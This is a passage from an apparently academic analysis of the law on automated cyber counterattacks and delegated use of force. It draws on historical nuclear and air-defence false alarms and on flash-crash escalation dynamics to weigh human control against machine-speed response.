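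People can be tricked too, but what fools one officer may not fool another, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on all of them until someone corrects the fault. Keeping the conditions secret helps, but secrecy is hard to maintain once the software enters foreign networks, where the other side may capture and study a copy. Secrecy also makes it harder for a parliament to examine what its government has authorised.

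### What a state may authorise beforehand

Kleczkowska would let machines respond to attacks that have begun, including a missile already in flight, but would not let them strike first. Before automating an anticipatory strike, a state would have to decide what "anticipatory" means, what data the machine should examine and how it would determine that force was the last resort. The state would also have to explain how to measure proportionality when there has been no attack to compare the response with. She thinks it more realistic for software to assess the threat and for a person to authorise the strike.

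This line is workable for missiles because radar can usually detect a launch. In a network, an order to attack may look like ordinary traffic, so a machine could easily strike first by responding to an attack that had not been launched.

Grimal and Sundaram (2017), in *Cyber Warfare and Autonomous Self-Defence*, consider a "cyber defence shield" that would intercept hostile data somewhat as a missile shield intercepts missiles. They conclude that the shield may not use force when no armed attack is under way or threatened. When an armed attack is only threatened, force is unlawful unless the state can rely on anticipatory self-defence, and even then the shield may be unable to tell whom to strike. Once an armed attack is under way, an automated forcible response could in theory be lawful if the shield can identify the attacker.

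They presume that identification becomes more likely as an attack gets closer to its target. This is true of missiles, whose path shows where they came from, but a malicious message doesn't become easier to trace as it gets closer. Elsewhere in the same article, they suggest that a state should perhaps be able to respond twelve to eighteen months after a cyberattack, because attribution may take that long, although they worry that such a late response would become an unlawful reprisal. Since attribution can take this long, a shield will seldom be able to identify an attacker within a millisecond.

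They conclude that an automated response would at best "have to be of a blocking nature". Blocking traffic on one's own network needs no justification, so in practice this conclusion rules out automated force in cyberspace.

Pre-authorisation partly solves the problem of identifying an attacker at machine speed. If analysts have spent six months establishing that B controls a particular server, the system doesn't need to identify the attacker from scratch and only has to confirm that the messages come from that server. The remaining risk is that somebody else has since taken over the server, which a system relying on the old finding may not notice.

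### Who may give the authority

A rule that lets software counterattack may start a war, and many constitutions reserve the decision to go to war for particular people or bodies. Deeks argues in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) that using autonomous systems to initiate force may amount to delegating that decision. A state that plans to use them this way should first find out whether its law allows its leader to delegate the decision.

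The precedents involve delegating to people. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, an interview with Deeks, reports that President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons. More recent presidents have let the armed forces launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. Deeks asks whether such delegations are constitutional, whether Congress may limit them, and whether it can at least make the president report them. Her examples of what may come next include a nuclear command system that decides for itself when to launch and a network defence that causes physical damage by setting off implants already placed in the attacker's systems.

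She leaves the constitutional question open. American presidents have long claimed the power to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress, and an automated response to a real attack would probably fall within that power. A response to a false alarm is harder to defend on that ground, because there would be no attack to repel, and a machine might have started a war that neither the president nor Congress had chosen.

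Delegation has drawbacks even when the delegate is a general. Deeks's longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, points out that the delegate may not act as the president intended, that junior officials are generally less sensitive to foreign policy, and that it becomes less clear who is politically accountable. A president can at least ask a general how he understands his orders, while the nearest equivalent for software is testing.

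The same article identifies gaps in what Congress, and even presidents, know about existing delegations. This weakens the reply based on rules of engagement, which depends on someone in office having made the judgement. If a president unknowingly inherits a counterattack rule, nobody then in charge has made that judgement. New governments should therefore have to renew such rules or let them lapse.

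Deeks also worries about legislatures, which already struggle to learn about small, secret operations. She values their involvement partly because public debate forces a government to justify a war with evidence. A legislature can debate the conditions that would trigger a millisecond-long counterattack, though not the counterattack itself. She recommends that legislatures gain more technical expertise and consider laws limiting how governments develop and use autonomous cyber tools. Within governments, she wants civilian policymakers and lawyers from several agencies to help write the rules, so that defence ministries don't write them alone.

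None of this changes a state's obligations under international law. A strike that violates A's constitution is still A's act, and a vote in A's parliament cannot legalize a strike that international law prohibits.

### What the official texts require

The main American text is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive relies on realistic testing and on limits of time and place, and does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that cannot finish its task within those limits must stop or get input from its operator.

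Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems do not select people as targets.

The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. Software that counterattacked a foreign power grid would therefore not need the high-level review that the directive requires for a missile that chose its own targets, though other rules might apply. Leys also complained that the original 2012 version hardly addressed when a state may resort to force, and he called the general neglect of that question "an astonishing blind spot". The 2023 revision still concentrates on how weapons behave once fighting has begun.

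UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The law therefore applies while a state is designing and training a system, not only after a strike. But the resolution doesn't bind states as a treaty would, and it doesn't settle whether a person must make the decision to use force.

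The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a submission by Erskine, presents the recommendations of an Australian research project, including a brief by Deeks. The brief urges Australia's leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and by what standards. It also suggests that Australia and its close allies state publicly how careful a country must be to avoid mistakes, since the law on this is still undeveloped.

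### When a state wrongly believes it is under attack

If A's system counterattacks when there was no attack, A has acted on a mistake of fact, a false belief about what is happening rather than about what the law allows. International lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state.

On the stricter view, a state that responds to an attack that wasn't real is responsible for the error, however understandable, because self-defence requires an actual attack, or an imminent one if the law permits acting that early. The wording of Article 51 seems to leave no room for an attack that a state merely believed in. Supporters also cite the International Court of Justice's statement in *Oil Platforms* that necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no discretion. Leys adds that force can't be necessary to stop an attack that doesn't exist.

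Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a limited excuse for an honest and objectively reasonable mistake made in an on-the-spot reaction, when the need to act seemed as pressing as the one Webster described. He finds some support in how governments reacted in 1988, after the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a military aircraft. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. The Tallinn Manual also says that a state's decision should be judged by the information available when the state made it.

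Neither side has conclusive authority. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court refused to let a state decide for itself what counts as necessary, but it did not have to rule on an honest mistake about whether an attack was under way. Governments' statements in 1988 are equally limited evidence, because they concerned one disaster and several came from close American allies.

A complete excuse would also take away the victim's right to defend itself, because a state may not use force against lawful self-defence. If A's mistaken strike on B counted as lawful self-defence, B could not lawfully resist, even though its people were under attack for something B had not done. A more sensible excuse would reduce A's blame but leave B free to defend itself and claim compensation.

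Leys expects automation to push courts towards the stricter, objective test. Investigators can ask a soldier why she fired, but they can't yet get a reliable account of why a complex AI system did. An objective test would also encourage governments to build systems that keep good records, because the state claiming self-defence has to prove the facts. He thinks keeping such records may be impossible for weapons such as Israel's Harpy, a drone that destroys radars by diving into them and may destroy the only record of what it detected. Haataja's proposal that cyber weapons erase themselves would also destroy the records, unless the software sends them back first.

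### What counts as reasonable for a machine

Those who accept the excuse still have to say whose belief must be reasonable. When a system counterattacks within a millisecond, no official in A knows about the attack, so none has a belief about it. A court could sensibly examine only the officials' earlier belief, held perhaps for months, that the system's alarms were reliable enough to act on.

Milanovic's excuse fits such a belief badly because it is meant for people who have to react on the spot and may misread what they see. A government that spent three years building a system was under no such pressure when it chose the training data, sensors and threshold. If one of those choices caused the mistake, A can't plead that it had no time to think.

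Design is the easiest thing to inspect. Investigators can ask whether the engineers used enough good data, protected it from tampering and gave the system a second source of evidence. Deeks's brief in Erskine's submission recommends contracts that give the armed forces a clear view of a supplier's data, training and known limitations. But a careful design doesn't make every use reasonable. A system built to protect a military network may be unsuitable for a civilian power grid, where equipment often fails when no one has attacked it.

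Tested error rates can mislead badly, even though they look more objective. As the earlier calculation showed, even a very accurate detector may be wrong about 99 alarms in 100. The useful figure is how often an alarm would be right in the conditions where the state plans to use the system. Deeks advises against deploying systems that are no more accurate than people, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. That is a sensible minimum, but no person can counterattack in a millisecond, so the relevant comparison is often with a system that only blocks attacks.

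The decision to deploy takes in the system's design and testing, as well as officials' choices about where it runs, which responses it may use and whether to leave it on during a crisis. Officials also learn from experience, so a first false alarm caused by a faulty software update might be a reasonable mistake, but a second one with the same cause would not be. So the test is probably best applied to the decision to deploy the system and keep it running.

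Even then, a state may have accepted a mistake in advance without knowing when it would happen. Suppose tests show that a system has a 1% chance of wrongly counterattacking in any given year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one wrongful counterattack is about 18%. If 30 states each run such a system, the chance that at least one wrongly counterattacks in a given year is about 26%. A government that has read the test results can hardly call such a strike unforeseeable, even though it will surprise whoever is on duty.

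Leys cites Stephanie Carvin's similar argument, based on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that complex and tightly connected weapon systems will inevitably have accidents. Even if she is right, some accidents will still be excusable. But to prove that it acted reasonably, a state has to show that the benefit justified the risk it knowingly took, which fell mostly on other countries. It isn't enough to prove that nobody intended the result.

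### Who pays, and who can be punished

Suppose A's system disables the server in C, and the messages turn out to have been routine check-ins from a spying tool. The server also ran an ambulance dispatch service, and two people in C die during the ten-minute shutdown, though nobody in A meant to harm them.

A is still responsible for what its system did. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including the officials who approved the rule and switched the system on, generally even if it didn't intend the harm. Whether the shutdown was unlawful depends on the tests of force, self-defence and necessity, and A can't avoid those tests by blaming the software. Kleczkowska also treats a machine's strike as the state's act, but she would excuse the state for "a fatal mistake" or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the data. That exception seems too wide, since most wrongful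 counterattacks would involve at least one of these.

Leys expects governments to try a different defence. A might argue that the strike was not its act, because the manufacturer caused the fault or the system exceeded the authority A had given it. This argument might help calm a crisis, because C's leaders could accept it without losing face. But it is legally weak, because a state answers for its soldiers even when they disobey orders, and it would be odd if buying a machine to do a soldier's work reduced that responsibility.

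A might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, examines this defence for wartime errors. A state cannot use the defence if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it accepted the risk. A chose to connect a fallible detector to a tool that could disable foreign computers, so the defence would probably fail on both grounds.

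A's position improves if B tampered with the system. If B had taken direct control of it and disabled the server, the act would be B's. If B had only corrupted the training data, A's officials would still have chosen to run the system, but B might share responsibility. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates the factual question of whether the harm would have happened without B's conduct from the legal question of whether the harm was a direct and foreseeable enough result of that conduct to hold B responsible. B would struggle to deny that the harm was foreseeable if it knew the system could counterattack and had corrupted the data to make it do so. C could then hold both states responsible, though it might never find out what B had done.

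If A acted unlawfully, it must stop, offer assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. Stopping may mean more than ending the ten-minute shutdown, because the same fault may exist in every copy of the software. Reparation can include repairing the damage, paying compensation and apologising. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm connected with Uganda's unlawful use of force there and other violations. But C can take A to that court only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

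Governments sometimes pay for harm without admitting legal responsibility, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner. Rebecca Crootof, whose work Leys discusses, proposes a similar arrangement as a rule. Under her "war torts", a state would have to pay for serious harm done by its autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. Leys suggests using the same approach when a machine fires in mistaken self-defence. Leaders could then settle the claim without accusing each other of aggression, which might make it easier to avoid a war.

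Punishing individuals is much harder, because international criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and whoever was on duty may have learned of the shutdown only after it ended. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression, and the engineer who wrote the faulty code was not in that position. The act must also be a manifest violation of the Charter, and a ten-minute shutdown approved in good faith would fall far short of that. A's own courts might convict someone of negligence or of falsifying test results, if A were willing to prosecute.

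The position would be different if a minister deliberately set the threshold so low that almost any odd message would start a war, and planned to blame the machine. The minister would then be using the software to carry out their own intention, and the main difficulty would be proving that intention.

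## False alarms in nuclear warning and automated air defence

A government needs evidence of how alarms perform in service to prove that it reasonably trusted its own. Nuclear early warning has the longest public record. Crews have watched for a missile attack day and night since 1960, and none has come, so every alarm reporting one has been false. The American files are the most open. Most of them involve NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

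### The moon over Greenland

The US Air Force's new warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later its pulses bounced off the rising moon, 240,000 miles away. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the echoes took 2.6 seconds to return but looked on the screens exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. An echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's 3,000-mile range would have returned in about three-hundredths of a second, and the designers had not allowed for echoes as late as the moon's.

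*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the signals NORAD received indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Such a figure can only measure how well the echoes fitted the explanations the designers had considered, which did not include echoes from the moon.

Some of the evidence that the alarm was false was in the same data. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, records that the system predicted no impact points and that NORAD and SAC both treated the alarm as false. McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, recalls in *BMEWS* that the speeds and angles did not fit a missile either. He must be wrong that staff shut the doors of NORAD's mountain headquarters for several hours, because the headquarters did not open until 1966. The accounts give no reliable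 timing, and Wright notes that some describe calm checking and others near panic.

A rule to retaliate at 99.9% certainty would have started a nuclear war in response to a false alarm caused by the rising moon, unless the rule also required predicted impact points.

### Exercise data on live screens

By 1979 the United States had satellites that detected the heat of rocket motors and ground radars that then tracked the missiles. Computers at NORAD combined the results and sent them to the other command posts.

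On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a mass attack from a test scenario. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Carter in a memo, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed over 200 missiles on their way from submarines, and the crew could not immediately tell that they were false. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records.

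The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute and officials judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different figures, with test data on the system for three minutes and NORAD confident after eight that there was no attack.

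NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape.

This American alarm would have been the hardest for a machine that relied only on the main display to recognise as false, because engineers had written the scenario to look like a real attack. A system programmed to retaliate automatically would have had three minutes of convincing data to act on. If it had required confirmation from the satellites or radars, it would have held fire, as the officers did.

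### The 46-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles coming from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The Pentagon's display stayed clear for twelve minutes, then also showed 200 missiles. It later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The alarm formally ended 32 minutes after it began.

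The same fault had caused SAC's display to show 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May. It recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the fault.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) attributes the false alerts to a faulty chip worth 46 cents. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. Staff at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers.

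An automatic rule tied to SAC's display would have been triggered on all three days. The 28 May alarm lasted six seconds, which was too short for anyone at SAC to act, but a machine would have had plenty of time to retaliate.

SAC had something like an automatic rule, though people carried it out. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown told Carter that SAC had to raise the bombers' readiness on any warning, however unlikely, because the aircraft needed time to escape. The rule sent crews to their bombers needlessly twice in four days. This did little harm, since they could switch the engines off again, but SAC still tightened the rule. Budura's military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), records that crews would in future wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or SAC received sensor data directly.

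Popular accounts of these alarms can be unreliable. In one famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. Kimball also writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had reasons to reassure the president, but he was also much better placed to know than Kimball.

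### The official counts

NORAD and the other command posts assessed warnings in three stages. Duty officers held a missile display conference about anything odd. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

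| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | Nearly 7 a day |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | One every 3.7 days |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | One every 4.5 months |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | Never held |

The routine conferences followed a change to the sensors or a real physical event that the sensors had detected. Computer and communications faults were a separate source of false data. NORAD's staff guessed that these faults occurred two or three times a year, but kept no records of them before June 1980.

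The Senate's count of four threat assessment conferences is probably right. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists five because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officials contained the alarm before it reached the level of a threat assessment conference, and the Pentagon's account agrees.

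Besides the exercise data and the chip, real objects led to two threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got the call at 4 a.m. and wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" he thought remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 the Soviet navy launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that this conference lasted five minutes.

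A machine that retaliated whenever an alarm reached this second stage would have started a war every four and a half months on average. All four alarms were false, as expected from the earlier base-rate calculation when real attacks are so rare. Waiting for the third stage would have kept the machine from ever firing, but only because people rejected every alarm before it reached that stage.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

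Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

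Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. But they could not have detected incoming missiles until some minutes after launch, so he had to decide before the lack of radar detections was much evidence against an attack. His argument about numbers was sensible but not conclusive, since Soviet planners also feared a strike aimed mainly at their leaders.

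Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His job was to assess the data and report to people who would advise the leadership. His role was also less decisive than many retellings suggest, because an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff by the time five missiles were on the screen, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). No one knows what his superiors would have done without his report. An automatic rule that relied on the satellites alone would have launched Soviet missiles.

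A second kind of sensor helps only when the first has detected something that isn't there. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a real rocket, a large research vehicle that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed much as a missile from an American submarine would. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the Russians worked out that the rocket was not heading for their territory. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though how close he came to any decision is disputed.

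A satellite would have confirmed the 1995 launch, because a rocket really had been launched. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 was also real, so a rule to retaliate once two sensors agreed could have triggered retaliation in both cases. The useful evidence in 1995 was the rocket's course, which took time to become clear, and a letter announcing the launch, which was in the wrong office.

### An airliner and two allied jets

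Automated air defence is closer to a machine-speed counterattack, because its crews decide within minutes or seconds and sometimes do fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

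The captain had three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The design also contributed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so he had to rely on what people told him.

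This case favours automation more than the others. A program that read the altitude and the code directly would have got both right. But it might still have fired if its rule had been to shoot at any approaching aircraft that did not answer radio warnings. The airliner did not answer them, and most went out on a military frequency that it could not receive.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, using criteria that were much too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide and lacked full communications with their headquarters, accepted the classification and fired. According to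 the board, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed if they had waited.

On 2 April 2003, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board pointed out that with so many aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

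Both Patriot crews were there to supervise the system, but this did little good because they had almost no time and hardly any information except what came from the system itself.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of human restraint involves a misread signal rather than a faulty sensor. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but it apparently never reached the crew.

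In the usual account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, calmed him down. That account depends largely on the recollections of one man, Vadim Orlov, who told the story decades later. Arkhipov described a different danger, which came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain could have taken this for an attack. Another captain from the same group of submarines doubted that Savitsky had seriously meant to use the torpedo. It is also unclear whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent, as he does in Leys's version.

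If Orlov is right, the case still gives mixed support to human control. A tired captain in a very hot submarine nearly made a catastrophic mistake, and another officer talked him out of it. An automatic rule to fire when explosions occurred near the hull would have launched the torpedo. The captain might also have launched it if the decision had been his alone.

### How much the record proves

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and credited the people who had correctly assessed the false data. Later sceptics, such as a writer for Warrior Maven, stress Hart and Goldwater's finding that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. But GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

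The senators were right about what happened in those weeks, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same false data could have had worse results during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test, as the National Security Archive's 2012 collection reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that low tension helped officers to doubt the November 1979 alarm. But Petrov doubted his own alarm in one of the tensest months of the Cold War, a few weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner.

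Brown, Hart and Goldwater all gave people most of the credit, but much of those people's work was comparing one source of data with another, which a program can do in microseconds. In June 1980, a program could have checked whether the sensors showed anything, whether the numbers made sense and whether the command posts agreed. But programs are bad at noticing faults that their designers didn't foresee. After 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed software to catch a repeat of the error, but the error recurred three days later and the software missed it. The record therefore gives clearer support for relying on independent evidence, with enough time to use it, than for relying on human supervision as such.

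Safe outcomes are also weak evidence of safety. If each of the 147 possible threats in the Senate's count had carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all of them ended safely, so the count alone can't quite rule out a risk that high. The sample is also skewed, because a nuclear false alarm that ended in disaster might have left no one to record it, most Soviet and Russian files remain closed, and the public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012.

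NORAD's computer system was already old when it came into use in 1979, having been conceived in 1968. Today's software could easily find a stuck digit, and a current AI model might well have recognised exercise data or an echo from the moon. But better equipment did not quickly end the problem. After NORAD had built a separate $16 million test centre and changed its message formats, GAO reported in 1985 that false events "have not stopped".

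Caution also carries risks. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that arrived while the false data was coming in, and Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one. A submarine-launched missile might have left the staff only a few minutes to respond. A system that waits until everyone is certain would never respond to a false alarm, but it might also respond too late to a real attack.

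### From missiles to networks

Real attacks are very rare in both nuclear warning and cyber defence, but cyber defence has far more innocent events. NORAD's staff could hold seven routine conferences a day, but no government could hold one for each of the million suspicious events a year in the earlier calculation. Software has to dismiss most of them without human review, which is a good reason to automate sorting but not counterattack.

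Missile warning is also easier to test than warning of attacks on power grids, which states do not rehearse on a schedule that others can watch. The Soviet Union regularly launched test missiles, so American engineers could test their systems on real launches. Wainstein and colleagues report that one radar system detected 198 of 210 Soviet launches in 1966 and 1967, so its designers knew that it missed about 6%.

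Missiles also produce better independent evidence. Their heat and radar echo are separate physical effects, and faking both would be very expensive. Quick checks on a network, by contrast, mostly use the same traffic.

Waiting is less dangerous in most cyberattacks than in a missile attack, even though cyberattacks are faster. Missiles aimed at bombers and command posts could destroy a country's ability to respond, which is why the National Security Archive (2019) describes striking quickly on warning as an enduring priority for American planners. Hackers cut off Ukrainian electricity for hours in 2015, and a state in that position can still respond the next day. The exception is a cyberattack that very quickly does permanent damage, such as wrecking transformers across a whole country.

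The responses differ most in whether anyone can undo them. Wainstein and colleagues point out that SAC could launch its bombers on an ambiguous warning and recall them later, but it could not recall missiles. Cyber responses vary in the same way. An operator can reconnect a substation, although its customers will have lost power in the meantime. Wiping a foreign disk is more like launching a missile, though far less destructive.

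For A's power grid, isolating a substation is equivalent to SAC's crews starting their engines, and the earlier thresholds already allow it on much weaker evidence than they require for disabling the server in C. Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who decided whether the country was under attack to be separate from those who would respond. A could adopt a similar safeguard by having one program assess the attack and another, with its own data, control the counterattack.

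Test data would be a particular danger. A's engineers will presumably rehearse the attack they fear, using a copy of the destructive component and simulating a failure to isolate several substations. A's ministers have allowed the system to disable the server under those same conditions. If the test data reached the live system, as NORAD's did in 1979, both programs might receive the same convincing data, and A would disrupt a computer in C because of its own exercise.

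## Whether delegation makes escalation more likely

If A's system disabled the server in C because of A's own exercise, A could apologise and pay for the damage. That becomes harder if B also has an automated response system, because it may treat the loss of the server as an attack and respond before anyone in A has noticed the mistake. Many critics of automated counterattack fear such an exchange more than any single error.

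### The argument and the 2010 crash

Their argument has four premises:

1. Rival states will both automate their responses, because neither wants to be slower than the other.
2. The two systems will react to each other faster than people can intervene.
3. Nobody can test beforehand how the systems will behave together, since neither state will lend the other its software.
4. Nothing will force a pause.

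If all four are true, a small error could grow into a serious conflict before any minister hears of it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Regulators have since added circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share if its price moves too quickly, "but battlefields lack these fail-safes", he wrote in Foreign Policy (2018).

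On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price of the contracts fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, and that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then began passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its previous close.

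At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price recovered. Many individual shares fell for longer, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent. The existing market-wide halts had not triggered because the fall was not deep enough. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a later proposal to restrict trading in any share that moved by a set percentage within five minutes.

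The comparison is apt in one important respect. The selling program did what its owner had told it to do, which shows that two systems can each work as designed and still produce a disaster together. But trading programs deal with each other all day, so a loop can start at any time, while a counterattack system should hardly ever act. An exchange also controls the place where the trading happens, so it can stop everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards. No one has that power over two states, and physical damage, such as a wrecked transformer, can't be cancelled like a trade.

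### When errors grow and when they fade

Whether an error escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose side A answers every hostile act with one *a* times as harmful, and side B answers with one *b* times as harmful. Each pair of responses then multiplies the harm by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if that product is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

Speed affects only how long people have to stop the exchange, since it does not appear in the formula. If the harm rises 1% with each response, it doubles after about 70 responses. Two systems that responded ten times a second would reach that point in seven seconds, while two governments that responded once a day would take 70 days.

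Poor information can raise the product above 1 even when both sides intend to respond in kind. If each overestimates the harm it has suffered by 20%, the harm rises 44% per round and doubles in two rounds.

People also escalate by mistake. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), the neuroscientist Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. This happened because people feel the pressure they exert less strongly than the pressure they receive, a bias that a pressure sensor would not have.

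The first premise needs narrowing, because a system that only blocks traffic does B no harm. In that case *a* is zero and B's system has nothing to retaliate against, so two rivals can automate any amount of blocking without starting a spiral. B might still be alarmed if A suddenly closed all its connections, since a state might do that before launching an attack, but B's government could take time to ask why.

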